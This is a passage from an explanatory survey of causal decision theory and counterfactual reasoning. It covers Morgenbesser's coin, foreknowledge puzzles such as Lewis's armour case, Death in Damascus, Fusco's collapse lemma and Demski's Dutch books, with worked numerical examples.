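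### Infinitely many coins

In *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, Goodsell (2021) tries to show that the intuition leads to a contradiction. In the example, infinitely many coins, none of which influences any other, all happen to land heads. A set of coins is "normal" if infinitely many of them land heads and infinitely many do not. Let c be any one of the coins.

1. The other coins do not influence c. By Morgenbesser's reasoning, c would still have landed heads if the others had been normal.
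2. The others are normal exactly when the whole set, including c, is normal, because one extra coin cannot turn a finite number of heads or tails into an infinite one.
3. By a principle called Substitution, suppositions that are necessarily equivalent have the same counterfactual consequences. So c would have landed heads if the whole set had been normal.
4. The same reasoning applies to every coin. So each of them would have landed heads if the whole set had been normal.

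But a normal set contains infinitely many tails, so Goodsell concludes that we cannot accept the first step. He rejects the reply that c is special because we are talking about it, since the argument for c works equally well for every other coin.

Goodsell brings the example closer to Morgenbesser's by putting all the coins except c inside a distant computer, which prints YES if they are normal and NO otherwise. It prints NO, and you toss heads on Earth. It seems you would still have tossed heads if it had printed YES. This looks like an ordinary use of the intuition, so Goodsell thinks that if we have to doubt it here, we should doubt it about the bet too.

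One could respond by rejecting Substitution. Goodsell accepts the principle, and Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories both imply it, but the philosopher Kit Fine used a similar puzzle to argue against it. A causal theorist has some reason to agree with Fine, because changing the coins in the computer seems to be a different intervention from changing a set that includes the coin in your hand.

Someone who keeps Substitution can limit the inference from causal to counterfactual independence, allowing it only for conditions that do not depend on all the coins taken together. Goodsell's contradiction relies on a condition, being normal, that depends on all the coins together but not on any single one. This requires infinitely many coins. With finitely many, a condition that treats all the coins alike and does not depend on c cannot depend on any of them, so it is either always met or never met.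 The results of all the tosses can stay as they are while you bet, provided that nothing else we keep fixed rules out your betting. Goodsell has shown that the general inference can fail, but the limited one still applies to bets like the one in Foreknown Loss and removes the source of the contradiction.

### How people reason

Psychologists have tested how much of the actual situation people keep when they imagine an alternative. Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, start from Pearl's models, in which we infer the background from what happened and then keep it. Their model keeps it only partly. Each background probability becomes a weighted average of its value after the evidence and its value before:

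adjusted probability = s × (value after the evidence) + (1 − s) × (value before).

The weight s is called stability. If s is 1, people keep the whole inferred background, and if s is 0, they draw a new one. In one of Lucas and Kemp's examples, cooking bacon sets off a smoke detector. Suppose you cook bacon on half of all days, and today you did. With a stability of 0.5, the probability that the background still leads you to cook bacon in the imagined alternative is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75.

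In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared this model with three others. They taught 47 undergraduates at New York University about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and B and C can each cause D, but none of these causes always works. The students first answered 23 questions about the hormones in general. They then read about five individual mice, judged how likely one hormone would have been if another had been different, and rated how responsible particular hormones were for D. Each student made 56 judgements in all.

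| Model | How people reason, according to the model | Students it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Structural Model (Lucas and Kemp) | They average the background before and after the evidence | 39.6% |
| Exogenous Sampler | They start from the inferred background and imagine a limited number of variations on it | 29.2% |
| Counterfactual Mutation Sampler | They start from the hormones actually observed and imagine a limited number of changes | 10.4% |
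| Baseline | They ignore what actually happened | 20.8% |

The first two models fitted about equally well. Their predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average counterfactual judgements, but the average correlation with individual students' judgements was only 0.64. Stability varied widely around a median of 0.26, with a few students keeping almost everything and others almost nothing.

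One of the models' errors is especially relevant to Morgenbesser's coin. In two of the mice, C was present and B was absent. When the students imagined these mice without C, they thought D less likely than the models predicted. They seemed to assume that B would still have been absent, whereas the models gave B a substantial chance of being present. Rehder and colleagues suggest that the students kept B as it was because they saw it as largely independent of C, and Schaffer's rule recommends doing the same. The researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

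The questions were also about what would have been likely if someone had *observed* a hormone to be absent. This allows people to reason backwards and suppose that the causes of the missing hormone were different, which a causal theorist does not do when she supposes an act. To test Phillips's diagnosis with Morgenbesser's coin, an experimenter would have to tell people that the process is indeterministic, check that they understand this, and ask about a bet. If people stopped accepting the counterfactual once they understood the indeterminism, his diagnosis would have good support.

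Even that result would not show how anyone ought to choose, because a typical way of imagining alternatives can be sensible for explaining what happened and still lead to a bad bet. Suppose a person evaluates the bet in Foreknown Loss with a stability of 0.26, giving that weight to the coin's foretold landing and the remaining 0.74 to a fresh toss. The bet is then worth 0.26 × (−$50) + 0.74 × $25, or $5.50, so she would take it and lose $50. The bet has a positive value whenever stability is below 1/3.

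### Keeping the coin fixed by stipulation

A decision theorist might therefore ignore the English conditional and stipulate that we keep independent events fixed. Causal models let us do this by keeping the coin's value, setting the act to betting and recomputing the payoff. According to *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Gallow uses this procedure to say what counterfactuals mean on their causal reading, which implies that you would have won Morgenbesser's bet. But one can use the same calculation to evaluate acts without accepting his account of meaning.

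Even Phillips agrees that Doyle would have won if he had stayed in *and* those cards had come up, which is the kind of conditional the calculation requires. Likewise, you would lose $50 if you bet in Foreknown Loss and the coin landed tails. A theorist can weight such conditionals by her credence in each way the coin might land, as Savage's formula does. Ahmed complains that building known facts into a supposition makes it useless for testing whether those facts are evidence of something else. But the bettor already has her evidence about the coin and only wants to know what the bet would pay.

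Loewenstein's objection that the rule is ad hoc is also weaker here. She asks why the meaning of a conditional should depend on what is causally independent of what. Causal independence already matters in causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they influence. The theory's reason for holding the boxes' contents fixed in No Difference applies equally to a later coin toss.

Stipulation does weaken Gallow's case. He uses a version of Morgenbesser's example to argue against ordinary chances, and he loses that argument if the English sentence is false. He still has the argument from Foreknown Loss, that a bettor who follows ordinary chances will knowingly throw away $50.

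## What to do when a foretold outcome depends on the act

In Foreknown Loss someone tosses the coin anyway, so there is a result to hold fixed even if you decline. If nobody tosses the coin unless you bet, there is no result if you decline. If the toss happens either way but your act changes the chances of each result, the result causally depends on the act, so Causal Independence places no condition on it. A causal theorist then needs another way of working out what would have happened.

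In the time traveller's game that Schwarz describes, a fair coin is tossed only if you play. You win $2 on heads and lose $1 on tails, and the time traveller has told you that every fair coin tossed today will land tails. So either you play and lose $1, or you decline and the coin isn't tossed.

If you play, you can be confident that you would have done better by declining. But if you decline, the news is no evidence of how your coin would have landed. You would have had an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1, so playing was worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1, or $0.50. Whichever you do, the other option seems to have been better.

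On ordinary chances, playing is worth $0.50 in both possibilities and you should play. On centred chances, it is worth −$1 if you play and $0.50 if you do not. With c for your act credence after the news, its expected value is

c × (−$1) + (1 − c) × $0.50 = $0.50 − $1.50c.

You should therefore play if c is below 1/3 and decline if it is above. As c approaches 1, the game's value approaches −$1. (Schwarz's post gives the limit as −$2, which must be a slip, since the most you can lose is $1.) Conditioning on playing and Lewis's written formula both make the game worth −$1 whatever c is.

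The formula for Foreknown Loss under Sobel's two-part rule had the same form. The dependence on c was a mistake in that case because someone who declined knew that betting would have lost her money, whereas someone who declines the time traveller's game doesn't know how playing would have turned out.

Schwarz uses the game to compare two tests of a choice. William Harper's test rejects an option if, assuming you choose it, another option has a higher expected utility. With centred chances, playing and declining both fail. With Lewis's formula, declining passes, because playing is worth −$1 even assuming you decline. Declining fails a counterfactual version of the test, which asks what the other option would have been worth if you had chosen it. Schwarz leaves the decision to the reader. If you are sure that you should refuse the game, you have learned that counterfactuals are sometimes the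 wrong way to think about your options. If you think that neither choice is rational, or that the answer depends on what you expect to do, you have a new argument against both Lewis's formula and evidential decision theory.

A reader of Schwarz's post doubted that anyone could tell you about the actual future without also telling you about counterfactual ones, since the truth of counterfactuals depends on similarity to the actual world. This is partly right, because your game does not influence the other coins tossed today, and they would still have landed tails if you had played. But a run of tails among independent fair coins is a coincidence, so it gives no reason to think that one more coin would also have landed tails.

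### Two coins with different chances

Your act can also determine which chance process runs. In a case Gallow calls Choosing the Chances, you must flip either a black coin, which has a 2/3 chance of heads, or a white coin, which has a 2/3 chance of tails. Flipping the black coin commits you to a bet that pays $90 on heads and costs $90 on tails, while flipping the white coin involves no bet. The oracle tells you the coin you flip will land tails.

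If you flip the black coin, you lose $90. If you flip the white one, the news was about the white coin, and the black coin would still have had its 2/3 chance of heads. That bet is worth 2/3 × $90 − 1/3 × $90, or $30. With c for your credence that you will flip black, flipping black is worth

c × (−$90) + (1 − c) × $30 = $30 − $120c,

so you should flip white if c is above 1/4 and black if it is below.

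You know that the coin will land tails whichever one you in fact flip, but you do not know that it would land tails whichever one you were to flip. Gallow thinks you confuse these claims if you refuse to bet on the grounds that the coin will land tails no matter what you do. He calls this confusion a fatalistic illusion. You have no control over what to believe about the result, because the oracle has settled that, and you come to think that you have no control over the result itself.

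To dispel the illusion, he imagines a friend making the choice while we watch. If she flips black, she loses $90 that she could have kept. If she flips white, she turns down a good bet that the oracle told her nothing about. In every possibility she takes seriously, she picks the worse option. This example supports the values at each world but doesn't tell her which coin to flip.

### Armour for a battle you will survive

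Lewis's puzzle about armour is different. You could spend all you have on armour, which would greatly improve your chance of surviving a coming battle but leave you a pauper if you lived. You receive news from the future that you will survive, and you have excellent reason to trust it. The news does not include whether you will have bought the armour.

Rabinowicz replied with a numerical example. He assigns survival a value of 100 and poverty a value of −10, and he counts poverty even if you die, since you may have a family to support. The chance of survival is 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without it. On these ordinary chances, buying is worth 2/3 × 100 − 10, or 56.7, and not buying is worth 33.3. The news makes no difference, and you should buy.

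At first he thought this was the right answer, but then he began to wonder. Once you hear the news, you are certain that whatever you actually do will turn out well, while the alternative still carries its ordinary risk. The values on centred chances follow from this difference.

| | If you in fact buy | If you in fact do not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying | 90 | 56.7 |
| Value of not buying | 33.3 | 100 |

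If c is your credence, after the news, that you will buy, then buying is worth 90c + 56.7(1 − c) and not buying is worth 33.3c + 100(1 − c). Buying is better when c is above 13/30, or about 0.43. So you should buy if you expect to buy, and not buy if you are fairly sure that you will not.

The news itself changes c. People who wear armour survive twice as often, so learning that you will survive is evidence that you will be wearing it. If c₀ was your credence in buying before the news, and your credences followed the chances, conditioning on survival gives

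c = 2c₀ / (c₀ + 1).

The threshold of 13/30 then corresponds to an earlier credence of 13/47, or about 0.28. Someone who was 30% confident of buying becomes 46% confident when she hears that she will survive, and should buy. Someone who was 25% confident becomes only 40% confident, and should not buy. In the time traveller's game, the news lowers a person's confidence that she will play, because playing makes it less likely that every coin tossed today lands tails. If she was 50% confident of playing, her confidence drops to exactly 1/3, where playing and declining are equally good.

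Conditioning favours keeping the money. Given that you buy, you survive as a pauper, which is worth 90. Given that you do not, you survive with your savings, which is worth 100. This verdict holds even if you slightly doubt that you will survive, though Rabinowicz says the argument needs you to be certain. More doubt reverses it. Suppose the oracle's reports are right 90% of the time, whether the soldier lives or dies. Your credence in survival is then about 0.95 given that you buy and 0.82 given that you do not, so buying is worth 84.7 and not buying 81.8, and even an evidential theorist should buy. If the oracle is right 95% of the time, the evidential theorist should keep her money.

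Lewis saw excellent reasons both for and against buying the armour, and admitted that he had no idea whether buying it was rational. He suspected that the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might presuppose something that is missing when people have news from the future. He also denied that saving the money is appealing only because people slip back into evidential reasoning, since those with the right view of Newcomb's problem may still find the armour puzzling.

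Rabinowicz's table supports Lewis on that last point. In the right-hand column, where the probabilities are conditioned only on the news, saving your money is worth more than buying. Each column supports a different choice, and a causal theorist can feel drawn to both.

### Would you have survived anyway?

One value in the table looks odd. If you survive without buying the armour, the value of buying it is only 56.7, because the table includes a 1/3 chance that you would have died in armour in a battle you survived without it. Gallow's version of the puzzle, Pauper's Problem, has the same oddity. Gallow sets the chance of survival at 90% with armour and 10% without, and makes survival worth ten times as much as the savings. If your friend survives without armour, he says, buying it would have left her penniless and exposed her to a 10% risk of death.

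That follows from sampling the battle anew whenever we suppose a different act. Resampling may be right if buying armour would send you to another part of the field, where different people would attack you. But if you would face the same blows either way, it is more natural to assume that armour never kills anyone who would have lived without it. A single background variable, such as the force of the hardest blow, could then determine what would happen both with and without armour.

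Rabinowicz does not work through the puzzle on this assumption, but the arithmetic is short. Of every three soldiers, one would survive either way, one would survive only with armour, and one would die either way. There are then two calculations to redo:

- If you do not buy and you survive, you are a soldier who would survive either way. Buying would have cost you your savings and nothing else, so it is worth 90.
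- If you buy and you survive, you are equally likely to be a soldier who would survive either way or one whom the armour saved. Not buying is therefore worth 50.

Buying is now worth 90 whatever you do, and not buying is worth 50c + 100(1 − c), or 100 − 50c. Buying is better when c is above 1/5. (Coincidentally, Gallow's threshold in Pauper's Problem is also 1/5, though his numbers are different and he draws the battle afresh.) At the opposite extreme, where nobody would survive both with and without armour, the threshold rises to 11/20. All these versions have the same stated chances and differ only in how the two potential outcomes are paired.

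The assumption makes buying the better choice for most people, but it does not remove the dependence on c. A background variable does not help with the time traveller's game either. Even if there is already a fact about how your coin would land if you tossed it, the news is no evidence about that fact if you decline, and playing is still worth $0.50.

| Case | Ordinary chances | Centred chances | Conditioning |
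|---|---|---|---|
| Time traveller's game | Play ($0.50 against $0) | Play only if c is below 1/3 | Decline (−$1 against $0) |
| Choosing the Chances | Flip black ($30 against $0) | Flip black only if c is below 1/4 | Flip white (−$90 against $0) |
| Armour, battle drawn afresh | Buy (56.7 against 33.3) | Buy only if c is above 13/30 | Do not buy (90 against 100) |
| Armour, one background variable | Buy (56.7 against 33.3) | Buy only if c is above 1/5 | Do not buy (90 against 100) |

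Hitchcock's rule, under which you suppose the act before taking in the news, gives the same advice as conditioning in every row.

### Counting the survivors

Someone who favours conditioning can point to how people fare after hearing the news. Imagine that half of 600 soldiers buy armour, and that 200 of the buyers and 100 of the others survive. The oracle tells these 300 beforehand that they will live. Among them, those who didn't buy armour are better off because they kept their savings. The results are even clearer in the time traveller's game, where everyone who hears the news and plays loses a dollar.

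But the 200 soldiers who went without armour and died never heard good news from the oracle. Her visits pick out the people for whom going without happened to be safe, much as her report in Sticker picked out the households where the marked gift held the toy. None of the 200 soldiers who survived in armour should conclude that it was a waste. Without it, about 133 of them would have died if we draw the battle afresh, and 100 if one background variable settles both outcomes.

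Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, doubt that comparisons of this kind can settle anything. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential theorist asks why the causal theorist is not rich, and the causal theorist asks why her opponent left $1,000 on the table. Each question relies on a standard the other side rejects, so neither question gives the other side a reason to change her mind. Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude that missing out on money in these cases can make a person look absurd, which is a real drawback but not a sign of irrationality. They extend this to cases of foreknowledge, where they argue that a causal theorist can keep her view.

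That fairly answers the charge that soldiers in armour end up poorer. It helps less with the dependence on c, where the causal theorist's own standard recommends buying at one credence but not at another.

### Could there be such news?

A causal theorist could avoid the trouble by denying that anyone can have news of this sort. Spencer (2020) does this in *No Crystal Balls*. He borrows the term "crystal ball" from Hall for anything in the present that carries news of parts of the future that are not yet determined, whether it is a pattern of tea leaves or a state of a time traveller's brain. Spencer argues that crystal balls are metaphysically impossible, though many philosophers think they are possible.

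One of Spencer's motives is to defend what he calls the Present Principle, on which a rational agent matches her credences to her expectation of the present chances, treating them as she would an expert. Crystal balls would be counterexamples, because someone who had consulted one would rightly be more confident of the foretold outcome than the present chances allow. The principle is simpler than Lewis's, since it needs no exception for inadmissible evidence. Spencer's other motive is to protect causal decision theory. Andy Egan and Huw Price have both used crystal balls against it, and Lewis set such cases aside. Spencer thinks that if crystal balls are impossible, they provide no counterexamples to the theory, and Lewis had no need to restrict it.

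Suppose he is right that trustworthy news of your survival can reach you only if your survival already has a chance of 1. If it is still open whether you will buy the armour, then your chance of surviving is 1 on either choice, and you should keep your money. But your survival may be settled only because it is settled that you will buy. Then the chance that you don't buy is 0, so the theory has no ordinary conditional chance of surviving without armour to use. You can't work out which situation you are in just by denying that there are crystal balls.

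Crystal balls are impossible, but people still believe in them. A soldier who wrongly thinks she has news from the future, or who is simply convinced she will survive, faces the same table of values and still has to decide whether to buy the armour.

### Death in Damascus

Gallow has a different defence. He argues that the dependence on act credence is an old difficulty for causal decision theory and is not specific to foreknowledge. The classic example, Death in Damascus, comes from Gibbard and Harper, who took it from a story by Somerset Maugham. In Gallow's version, you must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city you will choose and is waiting for you there. His predictions are extremely reliable, but your choice does not affect where he is.

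Suppose avoiding Death is worth 1, meeting him is worth 0, and his predictions are perfect. If your credence that you will go to Aleppo is 0.7, then your credence that Death is in Aleppo is also 0.7. Going to Damascus is worth 0.7 and going to Aleppo 0.3, so you should go to Damascus. But as you become more confident that you will take this advice, you also become more confident that Death is in Damascus, and soon you should go to Aleppo instead.

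If we replace Death with a fairy godmother who has left a cake in the city she predicted you would visit, then the more confident you are that you will go to Aleppo, the more reason you have to go there. Gallow says that causal decision theory "forbids your prediction" in the Death case and "demands" it in the cake case. The time traveller's game and Choosing the Chances are like the Death case, and the armour puzzle is like the cake case.

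The two patterns also differ in where deliberation leads. Suppose you raise your credence that you will perform an act whenever it looks better than its alternative, and lower it whenever it looks worse. In the time traveller's game, your credence will settle at 1/3, where you are indifferent and unable to choose. In the armour puzzle, you are also indifferent at 13/30, but any move away from that point gives you a reason to move further, so you will end up certain that you will buy or certain that you won't.

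Rabinowicz had drawn the comparison with Death in Damascus in his letter to Lewis, to show that this dependence can arise without any news from the future. The cases are similar, but the advice changes for different reasons. Death is already in one of the two cities, and your choice cannot move him, so every causal theorist in this dispute agrees about what each journey would lead to. The advice changes only because your inclinations are evidence of where he is. In the time traveller's game, it changes because of strong centring. A causal theorist who rejects strong centring and uses ordinary chances will still find Death in Damascus just as unstable, but should always play the game. Gallow's defence therefore shows that accepting strong centring gives a causal theorist no new kind of problem, but not that all causal theorists already had this problem about foretold coins.

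### News that gives away your choice

In the cases so far, the news has left open what you will do, but sometimes it settles the matter. Gallow imagines a choice between $1 and $100 in which the oracle foretells that you will take the $1. He thinks you should take the $100. The prophecy hasn't changed what you want or what you believe each choice would get you, so it can't have changed which choice is rational. If you take the $1, as the oracle foretold, you will have chosen irrationally.

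Gallow compares this to lying in bed before an important meeting. You know you will sleep in, so you know you will miss the meeting, and you conclude that there is no point in getting up. This reasoning is plainly bad, because your knowledge that you will miss the meeting depends on your knowledge that you will stay in bed, and you would lose both if you got up. He concludes that we should not always take what we know for granted when we deliberate, because deliberating well can destroy that knowledge.

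A harder example adapts a case of Stern's. Smoking causes lung cancer by blackening the lungs. You would enjoy smoking, and the oracle tells you that a future test will show that your lungs have blackened. Stern's view was that you may as well smoke, since you already know how your lungs will turn out. Gallow adds that hardly anything except smoking blackens lungs. The news is then very strong evidence that you will smoke, and if you do, smoking may well kill you. Your credence that you will smoke is then close to 1, and at that credence you should not smoke. As you become confident that you will refrain, you should start to doubt the oracle, or your memory of what she said.

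If a genetic condition also blackens people's lungs whether or not they smoke, you can refrain from smoking and still believe her prediction, and the example becomes another Death in Damascus. If you find yourself refraining, you probably have the condition, and smoking would have done you no further harm. If you find yourself smoking, you probably don't have it and should stop.

An act could also make the news misleading. Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss a case of Nikk Effingham's in which his future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Although time cannot be changed, you could trick the present Effingham into believing that there had been a war, poison him with polonium and send him back, which would explain his report without a war. Effingham thinks this would be rational. A theorist who holds independent events fixed should disagree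 if what you do to Effingham has no influence on whether a war breaks out. Poisoning him would then change what his report is evidence of without protecting anyone from war. Bourne and Caddick Bourne trace the disagreement to Effingham's view, which Price shares, that causal dependence is sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen.

### Is it a fault to depend on your own prediction?

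In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow accepts everything causal decision theory implies about the value of the options in these cases. But he objects that its permissions can lapse just because you use them, and its prohibitions just because you violate them. He calls such permissions and prohibitions "fickle". The objection is strongest where the theory forbids whatever you predict you will do. A person who asks what to do in the time traveller's game wants an answer she can act on, but whichever answer she gets will be wrong by the time she is confident of following it.

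The armour puzzle is less troubling in this respect, because either choice confirms itself. Under a principle of Spencer's, which Gallow discusses in the same paper, you may choose an option if you know that you will choose it and that it is better than every alternative. A soldier who knows that she will buy the armour can meet both conditions, and so can a soldier who knows that she will not. But Gallow argues that orthodox causal decision theory and Spencer's own theory of choice are both incompatible with this principle in general, so a causal theorist cannot rest her defence on it, even though it supports her view about the armour.

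Rabinowicz admitted that it seems very strange for the rationality of an act to depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform it. He concluded that if decision theory should always treat these credences as irrelevant, then Lewis was right that it does not apply to cases of foreknowledge. He has since argued that this assumption is questionable, using Death in Damascus as an example.

Suppose a soldier learns that she will survive a battle and is deciding whether to buy armour. Her credence that she will buy it is relevant because it is evidence about the battle that the news describes. If she will be wearing armour, the news is that a soldier in armour survives, which is little evidence about how she would have fared without it. If she will not be wearing any, the news is that she can survive without it. If she ignored her credence about what she will do, she would be ignoring her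 best evidence about which of these she has been told. But she has no reason to settle on one credence rather than another when what she does is up to her.

One could supply such a reason by comparing how much better or worse each act is than its alternative, given that you choose it. In the time traveller's game, playing leaves you $1 worse off than declining would have, and declining leaves you $0.50 worse off than playing would have, so declining is the smaller mistake. In Choosing the Chances, the two mistakes cost $90 and $30, which favours the white coin. In the armour puzzle, buying is better by 56.7 for those who buy, and not buying is better by 43.3 for those who don't, which favours buying.

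This gives stable advice, but when there are two options it amounts to setting c at 1/2 and calculating as before. It therefore ignores the evidence that the news gives about your own choice, although the news of survival doubled the odds that you would buy. The comparison also becomes less clear when there are more options. If the armourer sells two suits that differ only in colour, giving each option equal credence puts the credence in buying at 2/3 instead of 1/2, which could change the advice if armour had a different price.

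## Credences in counterfactuals before and after the act

Once you know that you have performed an act, your credence that you performed it is 1, and the act is part of your evidence. This can change how confident you are about what the act would bring about, even if you have learned nothing about causes.

In the friendly bookmaker example, the coin lies under a cup, and people are more likely to bet when it shows tails. Your credences are 0.1 for HB, 0.4 for HN, 0.3 for TB and 0.2 for TN. Before you choose, your credence in "if I bet, I would win" is 0.5, the total for HB and HN. Once you condition on having bet, it falls to 0.25, which equals your earlier credence in heads given that you bet.

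The two figures must match whenever counterfactuals meet two conditions:

- If A and S are both true, A □→ S is true.
- If A is true and S is false, A □→ S is false.

Among the worlds where you do A, the counterfactual is then true in exactly the worlds where S is true. So if you give A some positive credence,

C(A □→ S | A) = C(A □→ S and A) / C(A) = C(S and A) / C(A) = C(S | A).

Conditioning on A removes every world where you do something else, and those were the only worlds where A □→ S and S could differ in truth value.

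### Fusco's collapse lemma

Gibbard and Harper proved this result. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco argues that it is a problem for both their theory and one of its best-known critics.

Gibbard and Harper get the two conditions from modus ponens and conditional excluded middle. The second condition follows from modus ponens alone, because if A and A □→ S are both true, S must be true. For the first, suppose A and S are true. By conditional excluded middle, either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true. If A □→ not-S were true, modus ponens would make S false, so A □→ S must be true. The lemma also assumes that a counterfactual is an ordinary proposition, true or false at each world, and that the agent learns by conditioning.

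Andy Egan argued in 2007 that causal decision theory gives bad advice in a case called Murder Lesion. Mary would like to shoot a dictator, but only if she would hit him. She has evidence that a certain brain lesion causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. She is currently fairly confident of her aim and doubts that she will shoot, so her credence in "if I shot, I would hit" is high and the theory may recommend shooting. But if she shoots, she will conclude that she probably has the lesion and will miss. Egan thinks she should anticipate this and use the better informed credence now, which means replacing C(A □→ S) in Gibbard and Harper's formula with C(A □→ S | A).

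The replacement equals C(S | A) by the lemma, so Egan's formula is the same as the evidential theorist's. Egan wanted a theory on which an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and Mary should not shoot, but this formula cannot give both verdicts. Fusco thinks the result is uncomfortable for causal theorists too, because their theory adds causal information to the calculation and an agent who defers to what she will believe after acting removes it.

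Gibbard and Harper's own formula uses the credence you have before you act, so the lemma alone does not show that the formula gives evidential advice. That conclusion also needs Egan's claim that you should evaluate each act with the credences you would have after performing it. A causal theorist has a reason to reject this claim. With the bookmaker's coin, you would be judging betting on the evidence that you are someone who bets, and declining on the evidence that you are someone who declines. The comparison would then mix the effects of the acts with what they are evidence for, as it does when an evidential theorist chooses between Lefty and Righty. Fusco mentions a reply of this kind, on which Egan's argument is a disguised version of one that causal theorists already reject in Newcomb's problem.

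### Which proposals collapse

As Fusco notes, the argument needs only strong centring, not full conditional excluded middle. In terms of imaging functions, if every world v where you do A keeps all its probability, then A is worth V(v) at v. So after you learn that you did A, its value is Σ_v C(v | A) V(v), the news value. The result therefore also applies to Sobel's two-part rule, Rabinowicz's centred chances and Gallow's theory, although none of them assumes that every act has a definite outcome.

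The view that uses ordinary chances denies strong centring, but Fusco extends the lemma to Lewis's counterfactuals about chance. If you do A and the chance of S is x, then it is true that if you did A, the chance of S would be x. After you learn that you did A, your estimate of how probable A would make S is therefore

Σ_x x · C(the chance of S is x | A).

Fusco equates this with C(S | A), but that step holds only if your credences follow the chances. The table gives the value of the bet in three earlier examples, first before you choose and then after you learn that you have bet. In each example, your credence beforehand that you will bet is 0.4.

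| Rule | Friendly bookmaker | Coin of unknown bias | Foreknown Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chance | $25, then −$12.50 | $25, then $2.50 | $25, then $25 |
| Sobel's two-part rule | $25, then −$12.50 | $25, then $2.50 | −$5, then −$50 |
| Causal Independence | $25, then −$12.50 | $25, then $2.50 | −$50, then −$50 |

In the middle column, the chance of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2. Learning that you bet lowers your credence that it is 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.25, so you now expect the chance to be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.35. That equals your earlier credence in heads given the bet, so the collapse is complete even without strong centring. With ordinary chances, the collapse fails only in the last column, where you still value your bet at $25 when you are certain that you have lost $50.

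Someone who regards her choice as an intervention loses nothing by accepting the lemma, because learning that she intervened to bet leaves her credence in heads at 0.5. But she has to be right that the bookmaker's friendliness did not influence her choice.

Fusco would give up conditioning. If you accept that it might rain, your credence in rain should be above zero. Conditioning on a proposition can never guarantee this, because someone who had already given rain zero credence would still give it zero afterwards. So accepting a "might" sentence must change credences in some other way, and Fusco suggests that the same is true of counterfactuals about chance. She proposes that when you perform A, your new credence in S should be the chance you previously expected S to have if you performed A. The values before and after the act would then agree.

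This rule gives bad results in the first and last columns. With the friendly bookmaker, you would remain 50% confident of heads after betting, even though of every 100 people in your position, 40 bet and only 10 of those win. In Foreknown Loss, placing the bet would raise your credence in heads from zero to one half, as if the oracle had said nothing. Fusco offers the rule only as a sketch. It would need at least two exceptions, one for inadmissible evidence and one for acts that are evidence of something already settled.

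### Selling a ticket before the act

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski claims to be able to make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones. A Dutch book is a series of trades, each of which the agent is willing to make, that together cost her money however things turn out.

In the example of the bookmaker's coin, a trader who knows no more about the coin than you do offers you a ticket. If you take the bookmaker's bet, the ticket pays you $75 if the coin lands tails and costs you $75 if it lands heads. If you decline the bet, the ticket is void.

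1. Before you begin to consider the bet, the trader offers you the ticket for $10. Your credences are the four given above, so the ticket is worth 0.3 × $75 − 0.1 × $75, or $15. Buying it influences neither the coin nor whether you will bet, so a causal theorist can agree with this valuation, and you buy.
2. While you are choosing whether to bet, the trader offers you $5 for the ticket. You have learned nothing new. But you now evaluate the bet by supposing that you make it, and on that supposition heads and tails have probability 0.5 each. The ticket is therefore worth $0 if you bet, and it is void if you decline.

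| Your choice | Value to a causal theorist at the second step |
|---|---|
| Bet and sell the ticket | $30 |
| Bet and keep the ticket | $25 |
| Decline and sell the ticket | $5 |
| Decline and keep the ticket | $0 |

Selling is better whether or not you bet. You paid $10 and got back $5, so you are $5 poorer than if you had refused both trades and otherwise acted the same. The coin is already under its cup, so every causal rule gives these values, with or without strong centring.

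The ticket was worth $15 at first because its value was your credence in the act (0.4) multiplied by the difference between the causal and conditional values of betting ($37.50). Demski points out that the possible loss therefore shrinks as the act becomes less probable, and that the argument does not apply to acts you are certain not to perform.

### Foreseeing the second trade

You might protect yourself by thinking ahead. If you know at the first step that the trader will offer to buy the ticket back for $5 and that you will accept, you can see that you would get back only $5 of your $10, and refuse to buy the ticket.

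The trader can get around this by making the second offer regardless of what you did at the first step. He will offer you $5 to take the opposite side of the ticket, even if you never bought one, and you know that you will accept. By your present credences, you expect taking the opposite side to cost you $15, so you expect to lose $10 on that trade. Buying the ticket now for $10 gains you $5 in expectation, which reduces your total expected loss to $5. So you buy it, knowing that the second offer is coming, and you are then certain to lose $5.

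Demski uses the same device in an earlier argument, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, based on Death in Damascus. While choosing a city, an agent who is equally likely to go to either can pay 1 unit for a side bet that returns 3 if she escapes Death. She thinks she has an even chance of escaping wherever she goes, so she expects to gain 0.5. Immediately after choosing, she is certain that Death has foreseen her choice, so she accepts 0.5 in return for paying 3 if she escapes. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and she loses 0.5 either way. She gets the second offer whether or not she made the side bet, so foreseeing it gives her no reason to refuse the first.

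Foresight is therefore a good answer to the simplest sequence but not to the improved one. There it would help only if the agent could also commit in advance to refusing the second trade, and both examples assume that she can't.

### Bets that change the decision

A different reply is that a side bet can alter the connection it is meant to exploit. A reader of Demski's post gave the example of an agent who is almost sure to take the left of two paths. If she went right, it would probably be because a cosmic ray had disturbed her decision. She therefore expects disaster conditional on going right, although she does not think going right would cause it. To profit from this difference, a trader has to get her to go right. But if he offers enough to make that path attractive, she has an ordinary reason to take it, and taking it no longer suggests a cosmic ray.

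Demski's answer is to keep the stakes too small to affect the choice. In our example, the trader could divide every amount by 1,000. A ticket with stakes of 7.5 cents is unlikely to change anyone's mind about a bet worth $25, and the trader still makes half a cent. This answers the reader's objection in most cases, but not when the agent is exactly indifferent between her options.

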